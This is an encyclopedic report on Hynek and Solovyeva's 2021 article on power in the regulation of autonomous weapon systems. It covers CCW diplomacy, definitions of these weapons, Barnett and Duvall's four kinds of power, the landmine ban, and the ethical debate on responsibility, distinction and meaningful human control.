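# Nik Hynek and Anzhelika Solovyeva on power and the regulation of autonomous weapons

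## The article, its authors and the weapons it concerns

*Operations of power in autonomous weapon systems: Ethical conditions and socio-political prospects* is a 2021 article by Nik Hynek and Anzhelika Solovyeva about the politics of regulating these weapons. It appeared in the journal *AI & Society* (volume 36, issue 1, pages 79 to 99). An autonomous weapon system (AWS), once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A large coalition of non-governmental organisations and dozens of governments want a treaty against such weapons, but the states that lead in the technology have mostly resisted one. Hynek and Solovyeva try to explain this disagreement by asking what kinds of power the parties have and how they use them.

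Both authors work in the Department of Security Studies at Charles University in Prague. Hynek, the first author, is a professor of security studies and heads a research centre there on humans, machines and the international order. Solovyeva is a lecturer in strategic studies, according to the publisher's notes on the pair's later book, *Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They write as scholars of international politics but also draw on the ethical literature. Their references include two papers from the same 2010 issue of the *Journal of Military Ethics*, Ronald Arkin's case for ethical autonomy in unmanned systems and Noel Sharkey's "Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting".

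In the abstract, Hynek and Solovyeva observe that attempts to establish a ban have intensified, and so have "acts of resistance and blocking coalitions." They ask what this means for the emerging rules, how far regulation can go and what limits it. They also ask how weaponized AI, especially the lethal kind, fits into existing ethics and law while changing both.

States concluded treaties against anti-personnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers in much less than a decade each, as Hynek and Solovyeva point out in a later article, *When stigmatization does not work* (2023). With autonomous weapons systems, however, pressure for regulation and resistance to it have grown together. To study this standoff, Hynek and Solovyeva use what they call a power-analytical approach to security regimes. The approach traces four kinds of power within a security regime, which is the set of norms,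 political structures and actors that together regulate or prohibit something in one area of security. According to Vincent's master's thesis *In Corporate We Trust* (2023), which builds on the article, they apply the approach to states, intergovernmental organisations, civil society groups and technology companies.

The bibliographic index PhilPapers has listed the article since 29 August 2020, so the politics it describes date from mid-2020 at the latest.

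### The treaty and the campaign

At that time the main forum for the dispute was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which states prohibit or restrict weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. It had already produced one pre-emptive ban, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. Experts had been discussing autonomous weapons under the treaty since 2014. In December 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, to "explore and agree on possible recommendations", a mandate quoted in *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*. Progress was slow even on defining the weapons. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) reviewed the records of these meetings and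 found that many speakers in 2014, and some in 2017, thought it too early for a definition. In 2019 the group concluded only that a common understanding of the weapons' characteristics "could aid further consideration".

Most of the organised pressure for a ban came from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that formed in October 2012 and went public in 2013. It modelled itself on the earlier humanitarian campaigns and called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. One of its founding members, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, dates from 2009. By 2018 the coalition had more than sixty member organisations, according to Solovyeva and Hynek's *Going Beyond the "Killer Robots" Debate* (2018).

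Governments joined more slowly. Taddeo and Blanchard report that 30 states favoured a pre-emptive ban as of August 2020. Solovyeva and Hynek's 2023 article lists states from Pakistan in 2013 to Namibia in 2019, and treats China as a special case because its call covered only the use of the weapons. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, also counted about thirty countries demanding a binding instrument, of which only twenty-six belonged to the CCW. Under a consensus rule, even a much larger group could not have imposed one. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported that in November 2026 the treaty's 128 parties still could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

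### Which weapons count

The definition of an AWS given above is close to the one that the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross use. It also matches what the CCW debate has historically been about, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The definition's drawback is that, read literally, it covers weapons that armies have had for decades, including landmines.

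Solovyeva and Hynek have always preferred a narrower definition. In 2018 they reserved the term "autonomous weapons systems" (AWS) for weapons that ran on artificial intelligence, could operate without human supervision in open, changing surroundings, and could serve in both attack and defence. No AWS yet existed by that definition. By 2023 they had replaced these criteria with a two-dimensional scheme. The scheme came two years after the article on power, so it indicates how they think about the weapons but is not evidence of the wording they used in 2021.

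The first dimension is how much of an attack the weapon carries out by itself. An attack consists of detecting, tracking and engaging a target, a sequence soldiers call the kill chain. At the low end, the weapon only helps, for instance by navigating, while a person watching a screen decides when to fire. Further along, it completes the sequence alone against objects such as radars or incoming missiles. Solovyeva and Hynek call this autonomous non-lethal engagement. At the far end, it can do the same against people.

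The second dimension is the complexity of what the weapon does when it acts alone. Some weapons follow a software or purely mechanical script that people fixed in advance. Others use AI to recognise patterns, orient themselves in their surroundings and adjust their behaviour with experience. Solovyeva and Hynek put the words "selects" and "decides" in quotation marks even for these weapons, because people set the initial parameters and train the system. Their example is an aircraft that learned to find tanks from 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without, and was then tested on new ones.

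An AWS in their sense is a weapon at the far end of both dimensions. It can "select" a human target, "decide" to engage it and carry out the attack without a human interface. Set out as a grid, the placements in their text look like this:

| | Supports a person who decides to fire | Engages objects alone | Engages people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follows a script** | Predator and Reaper drones | Harpy drone, Patriot missile defence | Anti-personnel landmine, SGR-A1 sentry gun |
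| **Uses AI to adapt** | Reaper with AI object recognition | Russia's Bylina electronic warfare system | Kargu-2 drone (disputed), Kalashnikov's planned fire control module |

One scale would not be enough to classify a landmine. It kills without an operator when someone steps on it, so by that measure it is as autonomous as a weapon can be, but its only sensor responds to pressure and people chose where to place it. Solovyeva and Hynek therefore count it, with reservations, among weapons capable of autonomous lethal engagement and put it at the scripted end of the other scale.

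Israel's Harpy is a drone that can circle for hours until it detects a radar signal, then locks onto the source and destroys both it and itself. People set the target area and search parameters beforehand. Human Rights Watch has called it a precursor to AWS. Solovyeva and Hynek class it as scripted and non-lethal, since its intended targets are radars. "Non-lethal" is a strange label, because a radar station may well have a crew that the explosion could kill.

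South Korea's SGR-A1 is a harder case, because its targets are people. It is a stationary gun for guarding the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, and it treats any person it detects there as a target. Some sources say it can tell humans from animals and even recognise a spoken access code, but Solovyeva and Hynek consider these abilities primitive. Its location is the main safeguard against shooting the wrong person, since nobody may enter the zone and the system therefore doesn't need to distinguish a soldier from a farmer. Its autonomous mode is also optional, and operators watch through cameras. The authors called it a precursor in 2018 and the most significant of the precursors in 2023.

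The Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, is the only one of the four examples that might be an AWS in the narrow sense. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that such drones had hunted down retreating fighters the year before, and that their programming let them attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, denies this. Bode (2023) quoted its chief executive as saying that the drone cannot select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button", and noted how hard it is to verify which mode was in use. Solovyeva and Hynek add that makers have reasons to play down a weapon's autonomy to avoid criticism, or to exaggerate it to increase sales. The best-known case of what may be the first use of an AWS in battle therefore depends on a report that outsiders can hardly check. The panel published the report after Hynek and Solovyeva had finished their article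 on power.

The scheme has not led others to agree on a definition. Taddeo and Blanchard found twelve definitions in documents of states and international organisations, and some of them were convenient for the governments concerned. Britain, for example, defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No existing machine meets that standard, so Britain could easily declare that it had no plans to acquire such weapons.

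In November 2026, Lundgren and Wood wrote in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that there was still no broadly agreed view of what these systems are. By then the CCW's expert group had agreed on wording for *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, covering those capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood think this is far too broad, because it would include an interceptor that shoots only at missiles but could kill people if the debris landed on a town. Their example is as much of a problem for Solovyeva and Hynek's distinction between lethal and non-lethal engagement, unless that distinction concerns only intended targets. Sauer had gone further and argued that neither lethality nor autonomy is a decisive factor in the debate.

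Lundgren and Wood object to narrow definitions that require a weapon to learn or reprogram itself in the field. International law obliges states to review new weapons before using them, and no one could adequately test a weapon whose behaviour keeps changing. Such a definition would therefore make every AWS illegal from the start and settle the debate it was meant to inform. The objection applies to Solovyeva and Hynek if the adaptive end of their second dimension requires learning in use, but not if it includes weapons that learned to recognise targets before deployment and then stopped learning. Their text mentions both abilities without saying which of them a weapon must have.

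Lundgren and Wood's solution is a broad base definition, close to the American one, to which lawyers or engineers can add the terms their purpose requires. The broad definition is more useful for following the diplomatic dispute because it includes the weapons that the parties disagree about.

### The authors' other work on the subject

The article on power is one of a series of works that Hynek and Solovyeva wrote together. The earliest, a 2018 paper in the *Central European Journal of International and Security Studies*, sorts the arguments for and against autonomous weapons into six dilemmas, beginning with whether anyone can predict what the weapons will do. In 2020 they published a book on weapons bans more generally, *The Logic of Humanitarian Arms Control and Disarmament*.

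*Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2022, according to Charles University's records, although the publisher's copyright date is 2023. Its first half covers AI and military change and includes a chapter on the United States, Russia and China. The second half has three chapters on AWS, and their titles correspond to the pair's articles. One is on dilemmas, one is on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the sixth and final chapter is called "Operations of Power in Autonomous Weapons Systems Regulation". That chapter is a separate text from the 2021 article, despite the near-identical title.

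The 2023 article on the Campaign came out in *AI & Society*, like the one on power. In it, Solovyeva and Hynek argue that campaigners harmed their own cause through "over-securitization", presenting the threat as more urgent than expert debate supports. They criticize the Campaign's strategy but say they do not dispute the case for banning lethal machine autonomy or question the Campaign's ethical goals.

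## Four kinds of power in a weapons regime

Hynek developed the power-analytical approach in *Theorizing international security regimes* (2018), before he and Solovyeva applied it to autonomous weapons. A weapons ban involves military interests, bargaining and moral argument, so a full account of it needs concepts from more than one school of theory. But a scholar who borrows freely from several schools may end up with observations and no way to connect them. Hynek chose power as the "uniting device" for the borrowed concepts.

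### Three waves of regime theory

Hynek hoped to replace regime theory, whose standard definition of a regime comes from Stephen Krasner. In 1982, Krasner described regimes as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actors' expectations converge" in some area of international relations. In *Regime Theory as IR Theory* (2017), Hynek divided the literature into three waves and noted that most of it came from scholars of the world economy and the environment, not of security. In their book *The Logic of Humanitarian Arms Control and Disarmament* (2020), he and Solovyeva also objected that each wave copied a general theory of international relations, and that this rigid tie limited what scholars could learn about security.

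The earliest wave combined neorealism, in which states with no authority above them compete for power, with neoliberal institutionalism, in which international institutions help them cooperate anyway. Both assume that states have fixed preferences and weigh gains against losses. On this view, states create a regime because it reduces uncertainty and makes agreements easier to reach. Hynek finds the approach useful for asking who wanted a regime, what others gained by joining and why they complied. But these rationalists said little about domestic politics or how governments understood the rules they signed. He also takes up Susan Strange's 1982 complaint that regime theorists ignored hidden agendas and the grievances of the powerless. J. F. Keeley made a similar point in 1990 by applying Krasner's work to the Mongol and Athenian empires, which were not communities of willing members.

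By the early 1990s a wave of cognitivists had begun to ask where preferences come from. They studied shared knowledge and belief, including how the networks of scientists that governments consult on complex problems may change what a government thinks it wants. A group at Tübingen under Volker Rittberger did the most systematic work and named four promising subjects: legitimacy, argument, identity and history. According to Hynek, the group never produced studies of them. He also accuses the cognitivists of treating moderate critics of rationalism as the only respectable ones.

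The radical critics are Hynek's last wave. They draw on Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who studied how systems of knowledge shape people and their idea of what is normal. Hynek's best examples are Richard Price's work on chemical weapons and Nina Tannenwald's on nuclear weapons. Price and Tannenwald asked why governments regard only some weapons as deterrents, and looked for the answer in the history of moral argument, which calculations of national interest leave out.

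Hynek barely criticises this wave, so his criticism is less evenly spread across the three waves than calling them all failures suggests. Throughout, he rejects building regime theory on one "ism" at a time, and he proposes instead an eclectic position with power at its centre.

### Barnett and Duvall's taxonomy

Hynek took the four kinds of power from two American political scientists, Barnett and Duvall (2005). In *Power in International Politics*, they objected that their discipline favoured a single kind, in which one state uses its resources to make another do what it otherwise would not. They define power more broadly, as the effects of social relations on how far actors can control their own fate. This definition excludes free persuasion and voluntary joint decisions, which they consider rare.

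The four kinds of power come from two distinctions. The first is whether power works through interaction, where one existing party acts on another, or through constitution, where a social relation makes the parties what they are. The second is whether the relation is direct, between specific parties, or diffuse, at a distance in space, time or social position.

| | Direct relation | Diffuse relation |
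|---|---|---|
| **Interaction between existing actors** | Compulsory power | Institutional power |
| **Constitution of the actors** | Structural power | Productive power |

Compulsory power is one actor's direct control over another's actions or circumstances. Pointing a gun is the obvious example, but an actor can also use symbolic resources, as when a non-governmental organisation (NGO) shames a government into changing its policy. Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power, the best known, requires that the powerful party intend the effect. Barnett and Duvall drop this condition because civilians hit by accident in a bombing raid have still experienced the bomber's power.

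An actor with institutional power controls others indirectly, through rules and procedures. It might use them to keep an issue off the agenda. The actor doesn't own the institution; if it did, the institution would be an instrument of compulsory power. Institutions can also exercise compulsory power themselves, as Barnett and Duvall say the World Bank does when it uses its leverage over a borrowing country. Rules can keep favouring some parties long after the people who wrote them have gone, and in ways those people never intended.

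Structural power lies in positions that exist only in relation to each other, such as master and slave. The relation gives the two very different capacities and interests. It may also lead the weaker party to accept its place, so that the stronger one doesn't need to give orders.

Productive power, which does not depend on such pairs, consists of shared knowledge and ways of speaking that shape everyone, including the advantaged, and determine what people take for granted. Barnett and Duvall's examples include the categories of "rogue" states and "weapons of mass destruction". Another is the legal distinction between civilians and combatants, which protects some people and exposes others to death.

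Barnett and Duvall insist that none of the four kinds of power is the most basic or always comes first. Hynek and Solovyeva seem to relax this rule in their article on autonomous weapons. According to Vincent, they treat productive power as the place where "everything starts".

### What becomes of a regime

Hynek's 2018 paper uses the taxonomy to redefine what a regime is. Krasner defined it as a set of rules and expectations. Hynek adds political structures and actors to these norms, and in his definition power works through all three. *Regulating Global Security*, a volume he co-edited, describes the shift behind this definition. Realists treated power as an independent variable that explained why regimes arose, whereas post-structuralists see the regime as a site where actors continually exercise power.

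The political structures can be anarchies, hierarchies or heterarchies. In an anarchy no authority stands above the actors, and in a hierarchy some actors rank above others. Philip Cerny, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *After Anarchy?*, defines heterarchy as the coexistence and conflict of "quasi-hierarchies" that overlap across borders, economic sectors and social groups, so an actor can rank high in one order and low in another. For example, a country with a small army might carry more weight at a humanitarian conference than a nuclear power does. In Hynek's account such arrangements distribute privileges, but actors can reverse or rework their relations with one another.

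The paper appeared in *Global Prohibition Security Regimes* (2018), a special issue of the journal *International Politics* that also covered the regimes for nuclear and biological weapons. A comparative article in the issue arranged the cases in three clusters. The humanitarian one contained small arms, landmines and cluster munitions, another contained chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and an "unconventional" one put drugs together with cyber weapons. Four categories emerged from the comparison:

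- The perennial relevance of productive power.
- Contingent systems of differentiation, meaning ways of separating or ranking actors that could have been otherwise. An obvious example is the nuclear treaty's division between states that may keep nuclear weapons and states that may not have them.
- Real or imagined military centrality, which is how much armed forces need a weapon or believe they do.
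- Manipulation of categories. Britain's convenient definition of an autonomous system would qualify.

Productive power is the only one of the four kinds named in this list. That fits the later article better than it fits Barnett and Duvall's refusal to rank the four.

### The landmine ban

Roughly a decade earlier, Hynek argued in *Humanitarian Arms Control, Symbiotic Functionalism and the Concept of Middlepowerhood* that the campaign to ban landmines gained momentum because some governments, above all Canada's, had changed their thinking and let NGOs in. He rejected the popular story that NGOs had forced a ban on reluctant states. He did not yet use the four kinds of power, so this report sorts his evidence below using Barnett and Duvall's definitions.

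Productive power is the easiest to find. Canada's Liberal Party won the 1993 election with a programme that called for a broader definition of security. From 1995 an umbrella group of NGOs, Mines Action Canada, attended government meetings and taught officials to see mines as a humanitarian problem instead of a military one. This changed what mines meant, and charities now counted as experts on security. Teaching material from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium cites a phrase from the period, "weapons of mass destruction in slow motion", and a figure of one death every 20 minutes. Petrova argues that NGOs moved questions about the use of force from a closed circle of commanders and diplomats into public debate.

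Canada's position among states is a form of structural power. A state is a middle power only in relation to greater and lesser powers, and during the Cold War being one mostly meant following the United States. Afterwards, countries like Canada and Norway could lead on selected issues. They also had an interest in doing so, since a successful campaign would raise their standing.

Institutional power operated through the rules of the CCW. The consensus rule let opponents of a ban block it without threatening anyone, and the rules also excluded NGOs from the negotiations at the review conference that began in 1995. Canada got round the exclusion by including people from Mines Action Canada in its delegation, but a ban still required consensus. Lloyd Axworthy, who became Canada's foreign minister in January 1996, then took the effort outside the UN, in what became known as the Ottawa Process.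 States that wanted a ban selected themselves, so the new procedure favoured supporters as strongly as the CCW's rules had favoured opponents. Norway gave the international campaign an official seat at the talks it hosted in September 1997, a first in arms control, and 122 governments signed the treaty that December.

Compulsory power was directed at the states that held out. Hynek mentions that Canada used peer pressure to discipline them. Barnett and Duvall give their own landmine example, saying that activists successfully pressed the Clinton administration to sign the treaty, but the United States never signed it.

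### Sorting and explaining

Some parts of this story fit more than one kind of power. Hynek stresses that Canadian governments constructed the label "middle power" for themselves and changed its meaning as needed, which makes it look productive as well as structural. Stigma also fits more than one kind. A post on the blog Duck of Minerva describes how humanitarians call out states that use banned weapons, in a kind of "persuasive humiliation". The rebuke puts direct pressure on one government and also shapes how everyone else understands the weapon.

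Barnett and Duvall's taxonomy allows this kind of overlap. They want the concepts to be mutually exclusive, but one event can involve several kinds of power, and they find three in a single UN programme on corporate conduct, the Global Compact. A more serious problem is that other scholars have difficulty applying the definitions. *Power in global governance*, a typology from the field of global health, matches eight types of power to Barnett and Duvall's four. Structural, moral and discursive power each fall under two of the four, and network power fits none. Similarly, Vincent attributes to technology companies a kind of power that Hynek and Solovyeva did not. A different objection comes from *Uncertainty, Risk, Power and the Limits of International Relations Theory*, which groups coercion, institutions and structures as "control power" and contrasts them with "protean power", the power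 of actors who improvise well when nobody can calculate the risks. If protean power is a separate kind, the taxonomy isn't exhaustive either.

The bigger weakness is that nobody could have predicted from the table how differently the campaigns against landmines and autonomous weapons would turn out. NGOs presented both weapons as humanitarian problems, and both times the CCW's consensus rule stood in their way. The landmine campaign had its treaty five years after it began, while the campaign against autonomous weapons still has none after more than a decade. Rosert and Sauer, in *How not to stop the killer robots*, got further by comparing autonomous weapons with landmines and blinding lasers on features of the issue, the actors and the institutions. They concluded that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was unlikely to get a binding instrument through the CCW, because it had modelled its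 strategy on earlier successes that differed from its own case. Their prediction was testable and still held as of November 2026.

It is harder to say what would count against Hynek's scheme. A ban that governments adopted out of conviction might. Garcia describes humanitarian security regimes as "driven by altruistic imperatives", and if free argument had convinced governments to give up mines, power in Barnett and Duvall's sense would have had little to do with it. But an analyst could always answer that productive power had created the conviction. Without a test, fixed in advance, for distinguishing free persuasion from productive power, no evidence could refute the claim that power is at work in every regime.

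Recent departures from the treaties are a more practical test. Policy Exchange's *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions* reports that Poland and the Baltic states signalled in March 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty, and that Finland had been considering the same step because of the threat from Russia. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* notes that Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty that year. Rationalists can explain these decisions simply, since the disadvantages of keeping a ban grew with the danger. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Follow-up initiatives and challenges* also observes that the humanitarian bans arose at a time of relative security.

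Hynek's approach can also accommodate the departures from the treaty. Military centrality is one of the four categories, and the argument over what mines mean has reopened. An essay from CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls deterrence "the most humane policy of all", using the campaigners' own vocabulary to argue against them. This is part of the story, and a cost-benefit account would miss it. But if the same states had stayed in the treaty, an analyst could have credited productive power with keeping them there.

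The best defence of the scheme is Hynek's case for combining theories. He keeps the rationalists' questions about incentives and compliance, the cognitivists' about knowledge and the post-structuralists' about meaning, and uses power to connect the answers. Barnett and Duvall similarly argue that the kinds of power shape one another, so a scholar who discards one misses something. *Changing History* supports this, arguing that the end of the Cold War cannot by itself explain the success of humanitarian arms control because that explanation leaves out interactions of power. Hynek also cites with approval a conversation in which Foucault and Gilles Deleuze treat theory as a "box of tools". By that standard, failure to predict is not a serious fault if the tools help scholars notice things others have overlooked. Hynek's study of landmines did find something others had overlooked, which was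 how much the campaign owed to governments that had already decided to listen, but he did not use the four kinds of power to find it.

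## The ethical debate as a form of power

According to Vincent, Hynek and Solovyeva give productive power a special place because framing and ways of speaking are integral to how the actors judge autonomous weapons ethically. A government that sees such a weapon as a more precise missile will mostly ask whether it works, while one that sees it as a machine deciding who dies may want to ban it before anyone builds it.

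Opinion polls suggest that support for autonomous weapons can depend heavily on how the weapons are described. Vincent cites an Ipsos survey of 28 countries from early 2021, in which 61% of adults opposed fully autonomous weapons. In Michael Horowitz's 2016 survey of Americans, 61% were willing to support such weapons if they were the most effective way to protect US troops. The surveys covered different people in different years, so the contrast is only suggestive. But Horowitz also found that support for developing the weapons rose significantly when he mentioned military necessity or development by other countries. Some of this increase may reflect ordinary reasoning from new information, and Barnett and Duvall would not count free persuasion as power.

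The origins of the campaign are better evidence. *Operations of power in autonomous weapon systems* cites Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro as well as Arkin and Sharkey. In 2009 Sparrow, Sharkey, Asaro and Jürgen Altmann wrote the mission statement of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which later helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The people who supplied the moral arguments against the weapons therefore also helped organise the opposition. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* includes the sentence "We declared a new principle."

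It's less clear that everything *starts* there. Lethal robots had featured in most US forces' plans since 2004, three years before Sparrow's paper on them. One could answer that the plans also framed the weapons, by presenting full autonomy as the natural last stage of a progression. But if military planning counts as productive power too, the claim that everything starts there is as hard to refute as the claim that power is at work in every regime.

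### Responsibility for the dead

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but not one that could justify the attack. Sparrow asks whom a court should try for the war crime.

He assumes that a war can be just only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. To kill people without anyone answering for it is to treat them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. Accidents will happen, but a weapon that *typically* leaves nobody to blame is unethical. Sparrow then considers the candidates:

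- **The programmers.** They are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers of the risk, and a machine that learns from experience may do things they could not predict. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- **The commanding officer.** Armies prefer this answer, and it works for artillery, where the officer accepts the risk of a stray shell. But the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less the officer's order determines what it does.
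- **The machine.** Holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and punishment requires suffering that people find morally compelling. A robot that could suffer like this would be a moral person, and sending it to die in a soldier's place would defeat the purpose of building it.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't control them but too immature to answer for what they do. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem, but he expects armies to eventually drop the requirement because combat is getting faster and an enemy can jam the link to the operator.

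Zac Cogley disputes the last step in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve the whole problem, because responsibility in a hierarchy never had to rest on one person. The strongest reply holds the officer responsible for the risk rather than the killing. An officer who releases a weapon knowing that it might attack surrendering soldiers has already done something wrong, and a court could punish that recklessness without claiming that the officer chose the victims. Sparrow could still object that nobody answers for the choice of victims. The disagreement is therefore over whether the dead are owed someone who answers for that choice, or only someone who answers for the danger.

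Sparrow's argument also covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. He accepts that the weapons of 2007 were morally similar to other long-range weapons, and his trilemma applies only to machines with something like beliefs and goals of their own. Many of the systems diplomats discuss under the broad definition lack these.

### Obeying the laws of war

Sharkey's objection applies to much simpler machines. In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), he warns that they could breach two principles of humanitarian law: distinction, which requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he writes that sensors might establish that something is a human being, but not much else, and that British teenagers could beat surveillance cameras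 by wearing hooded jackets.

The example of the hoods is dated, since machines are much better at recognising images now. But part of the problem is conceptual. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered, so recognising a uniform isn't enough. The law also has no clear definition of a civilian for a programmer to use, and better cameras would not provide one.

Arkin, a roboticist, accepts the same legal standard but reaches the opposite conclusion. As Vincent and Solovyeva and Hynek report it, his *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) begins with the poor record of human soldiers. Fear, anger and vengefulness cloud their judgement, and even trained people are unlikely to keep to the laws of war. A robot has none of these emotions and no need to preserve itself, so it could hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. It could also monitor the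 soldiers fighting alongside it and report their crimes. If engineers can program it to follow the law, it might do so better than people do. By 2018 Arkin was writing of a "moral imperative" to use such machines.

The best reply to Sharkey is that distinction is a duty of combatants, not an ability every weapon must have. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics misunderstand the principle and ignore how armed forces develop and deploy these systems. On this view, a commander can obey the law with a crude weapon by using it only where there are no civilians, as in Korea's demilitarized zone. Schulzke, in *Robots as weapons in just wars*, proposes programming robots to fire only at the most clearly hostile targets, but he advises against using them in counterinsurgency, where they might alienate the population. These replies work at sea or in an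 empty desert, but they are much weaker in a town where fighters dress like civilians.

Sparrow's imaginary bomber is a useful counterexample to Arkin, because it could have killed its prisoners out of pure calculation. Removing anger removes one cause of atrocities, but a machine could commit them for other reasons, and a fault in its software would be repeated in every copy. Soldiers also feel mercy, which sometimes stops them from shooting. Bellaby (2021) adds in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that the restrictions of their code keep such weapons from being full ethical agents. Bellaby's point is weaker than it looks, because Arkin's argument requires only a machine that breaks the law less often than soldiers do. Whether anyone can build one is an empirical question.

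That makes distinction a risky argument for campaigners to depend on. Rosert and Sauer acknowledged, in Vincent's summary, that it may stop being valid as targeting software improves, and they recommended putting human dignity first. Sparrow moved in the same direction in *Robots and respect* (2016), where he granted that the ethical case for autonomous targeting was stronger than critics had allowed, and objected instead that the weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) rejects this objection too, arguing that there is no real moral difference here between autonomous weapons and ones that armies already accept.

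In *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, Asaro (2010) pointed out that even a robot army that obeyed every rule of combat could fight for an unjust cause. Just war theory judges the decision to go to war separately from conduct within it. Asaro examined both in *How Just Could a Robot War Be?* (2008), using Michael Walzer's version of the theory. He described a "push-button" war in which one side kills from a distance without immediate risk to itself. Only a country with a rich and elaborate economy could field such an army. An enemy with no soldiers to shoot at might then treat the civilians behind that economy as the next-best legitimate target, so a policy meant to protect soldiers could endanger civilians.

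An obvious reply is that weapons don't determine whether a cause is just. Body armour also reduces deaths on the side that has it, and nobody calls it immoral for that reason. A country resisting an invasion may be entitled to any defence that reduces its own losses. The remaining objection is a prediction that governments will start more unjustified wars if they risk fewer of their own people. That could well be true, but it needs evidence about how governments behave.

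### The six dilemmas

The six dilemmas in Solovyeva and Hynek's 2018 paper break these and many other arguments into smaller claims.

| Dilemma | Case against the weapons | Case for them | Which of the four arguments it takes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictability** | Programmers can't foresee every situation, and a learning machine may change its own rules | Soldiers are unpredictable too, and people write all the software | Sparrow on machines that escape their makers' control |
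| **Dehumanised decisions** | Machines lack mercy, moral judgement and the ability to refuse an illegal order | They also lack fear, hatred and fatigue | Arkin on human failings; Asaro on how value-laden "friend" and "foe" are |
| **Depersonalised enemies** | Algorithms turn people into objects, which makes killing easier | Bombs and artillery already kill impersonally, and more accurate weapons could save lives | Sharkey on the moral disengagement of those who kill remotely |
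| **Humans and machines fighting together** | Soldiers may trust robots too much, or die defending or recovering them | Robots can take the most dangerous tasks | Arkin on sparing soldiers psychological injury |
| **Strategy** | Arms races, accidental wars and a lower threshold for fighting | Faster, better-informed decisions and less destructive wars | Asaro on push-button war; Sparrow on the pressure to remove human oversight |
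| **Law** | Machines can't interpret vague rules, and nobody answers for their crimes | Legality depends on how people use a weapon, and someone always launches it | Sparrow on responsibility; the dispute between Sharkey and Arkin over compliance |

The scheme shows how far the debate extends beyond these four authors. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, for example, argue that a state could easily cheat an arms inspection by changing a weapon's software back minutes later. The scheme also separates claims that people often treat as one, since someone could accept Arkin's view of human failings and still fear accidental wars.

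But the paired arguments don't always address the same point. Under the third dilemma, defenders of the weapons say that seeing the killer's eyes doesn't make a death any better. This responds to a claim about what dying is like for the victim, but not to Sparrow's claim that someone must take responsibility for the decision, which would hold even if the victim felt nothing.

Solovyeva and Hynek say they do not take sides, and they reject the term "killer robots" as emotive and one-sided. Yet in four of the six dilemmas, the case for the weapons opens under a heading that begins "Biased framing", while no heading accuses the defenders of bias. The charge against the critics may be fair, since they do sometimes compare robots with an idealised soldier. But by using that label, Solovyeva and Hynek tell readers how to judge the critics' argument, which is the kind of influence they later studied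 as productive power.

### What human control requires

Many participants in the debate have tried to answer all these objections with a single requirement, that people keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, observe that the principle was widely accepted even though policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant. Some scholars thought NATO's existing targeting procedures would satisfy it. Others, including Asaro, insisted that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

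Hynek and Solovyeva's approach is well suited to explaining why the phrase "meaningful human control" spread. It probably did so partly because governments with different policies could all endorse it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead ask what would have to be true of a system for people really to control it. They adapt John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which says that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derive two necessary conditions for control.

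The first is *tracking*. A system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of human beings, and it must do so reliably, not by luck. Suppose an officer uses some method to find out whether children are present at a target. The method tracks that fact if both of these hold:

1. If there were no children, the method would not report any.
2. If there were children, the method would report them.

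One image classifier gave good results but failed this kind of test. It told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon must also change its behaviour when the human reasons change. If the presence of children is a reason to call off an attack, the weapon has to call it off.

The second condition, *tracing*, is that it must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink. Similarly, a commander might be responsible for deploying a system without checking what it could do, and a designer for making such a check impossible.

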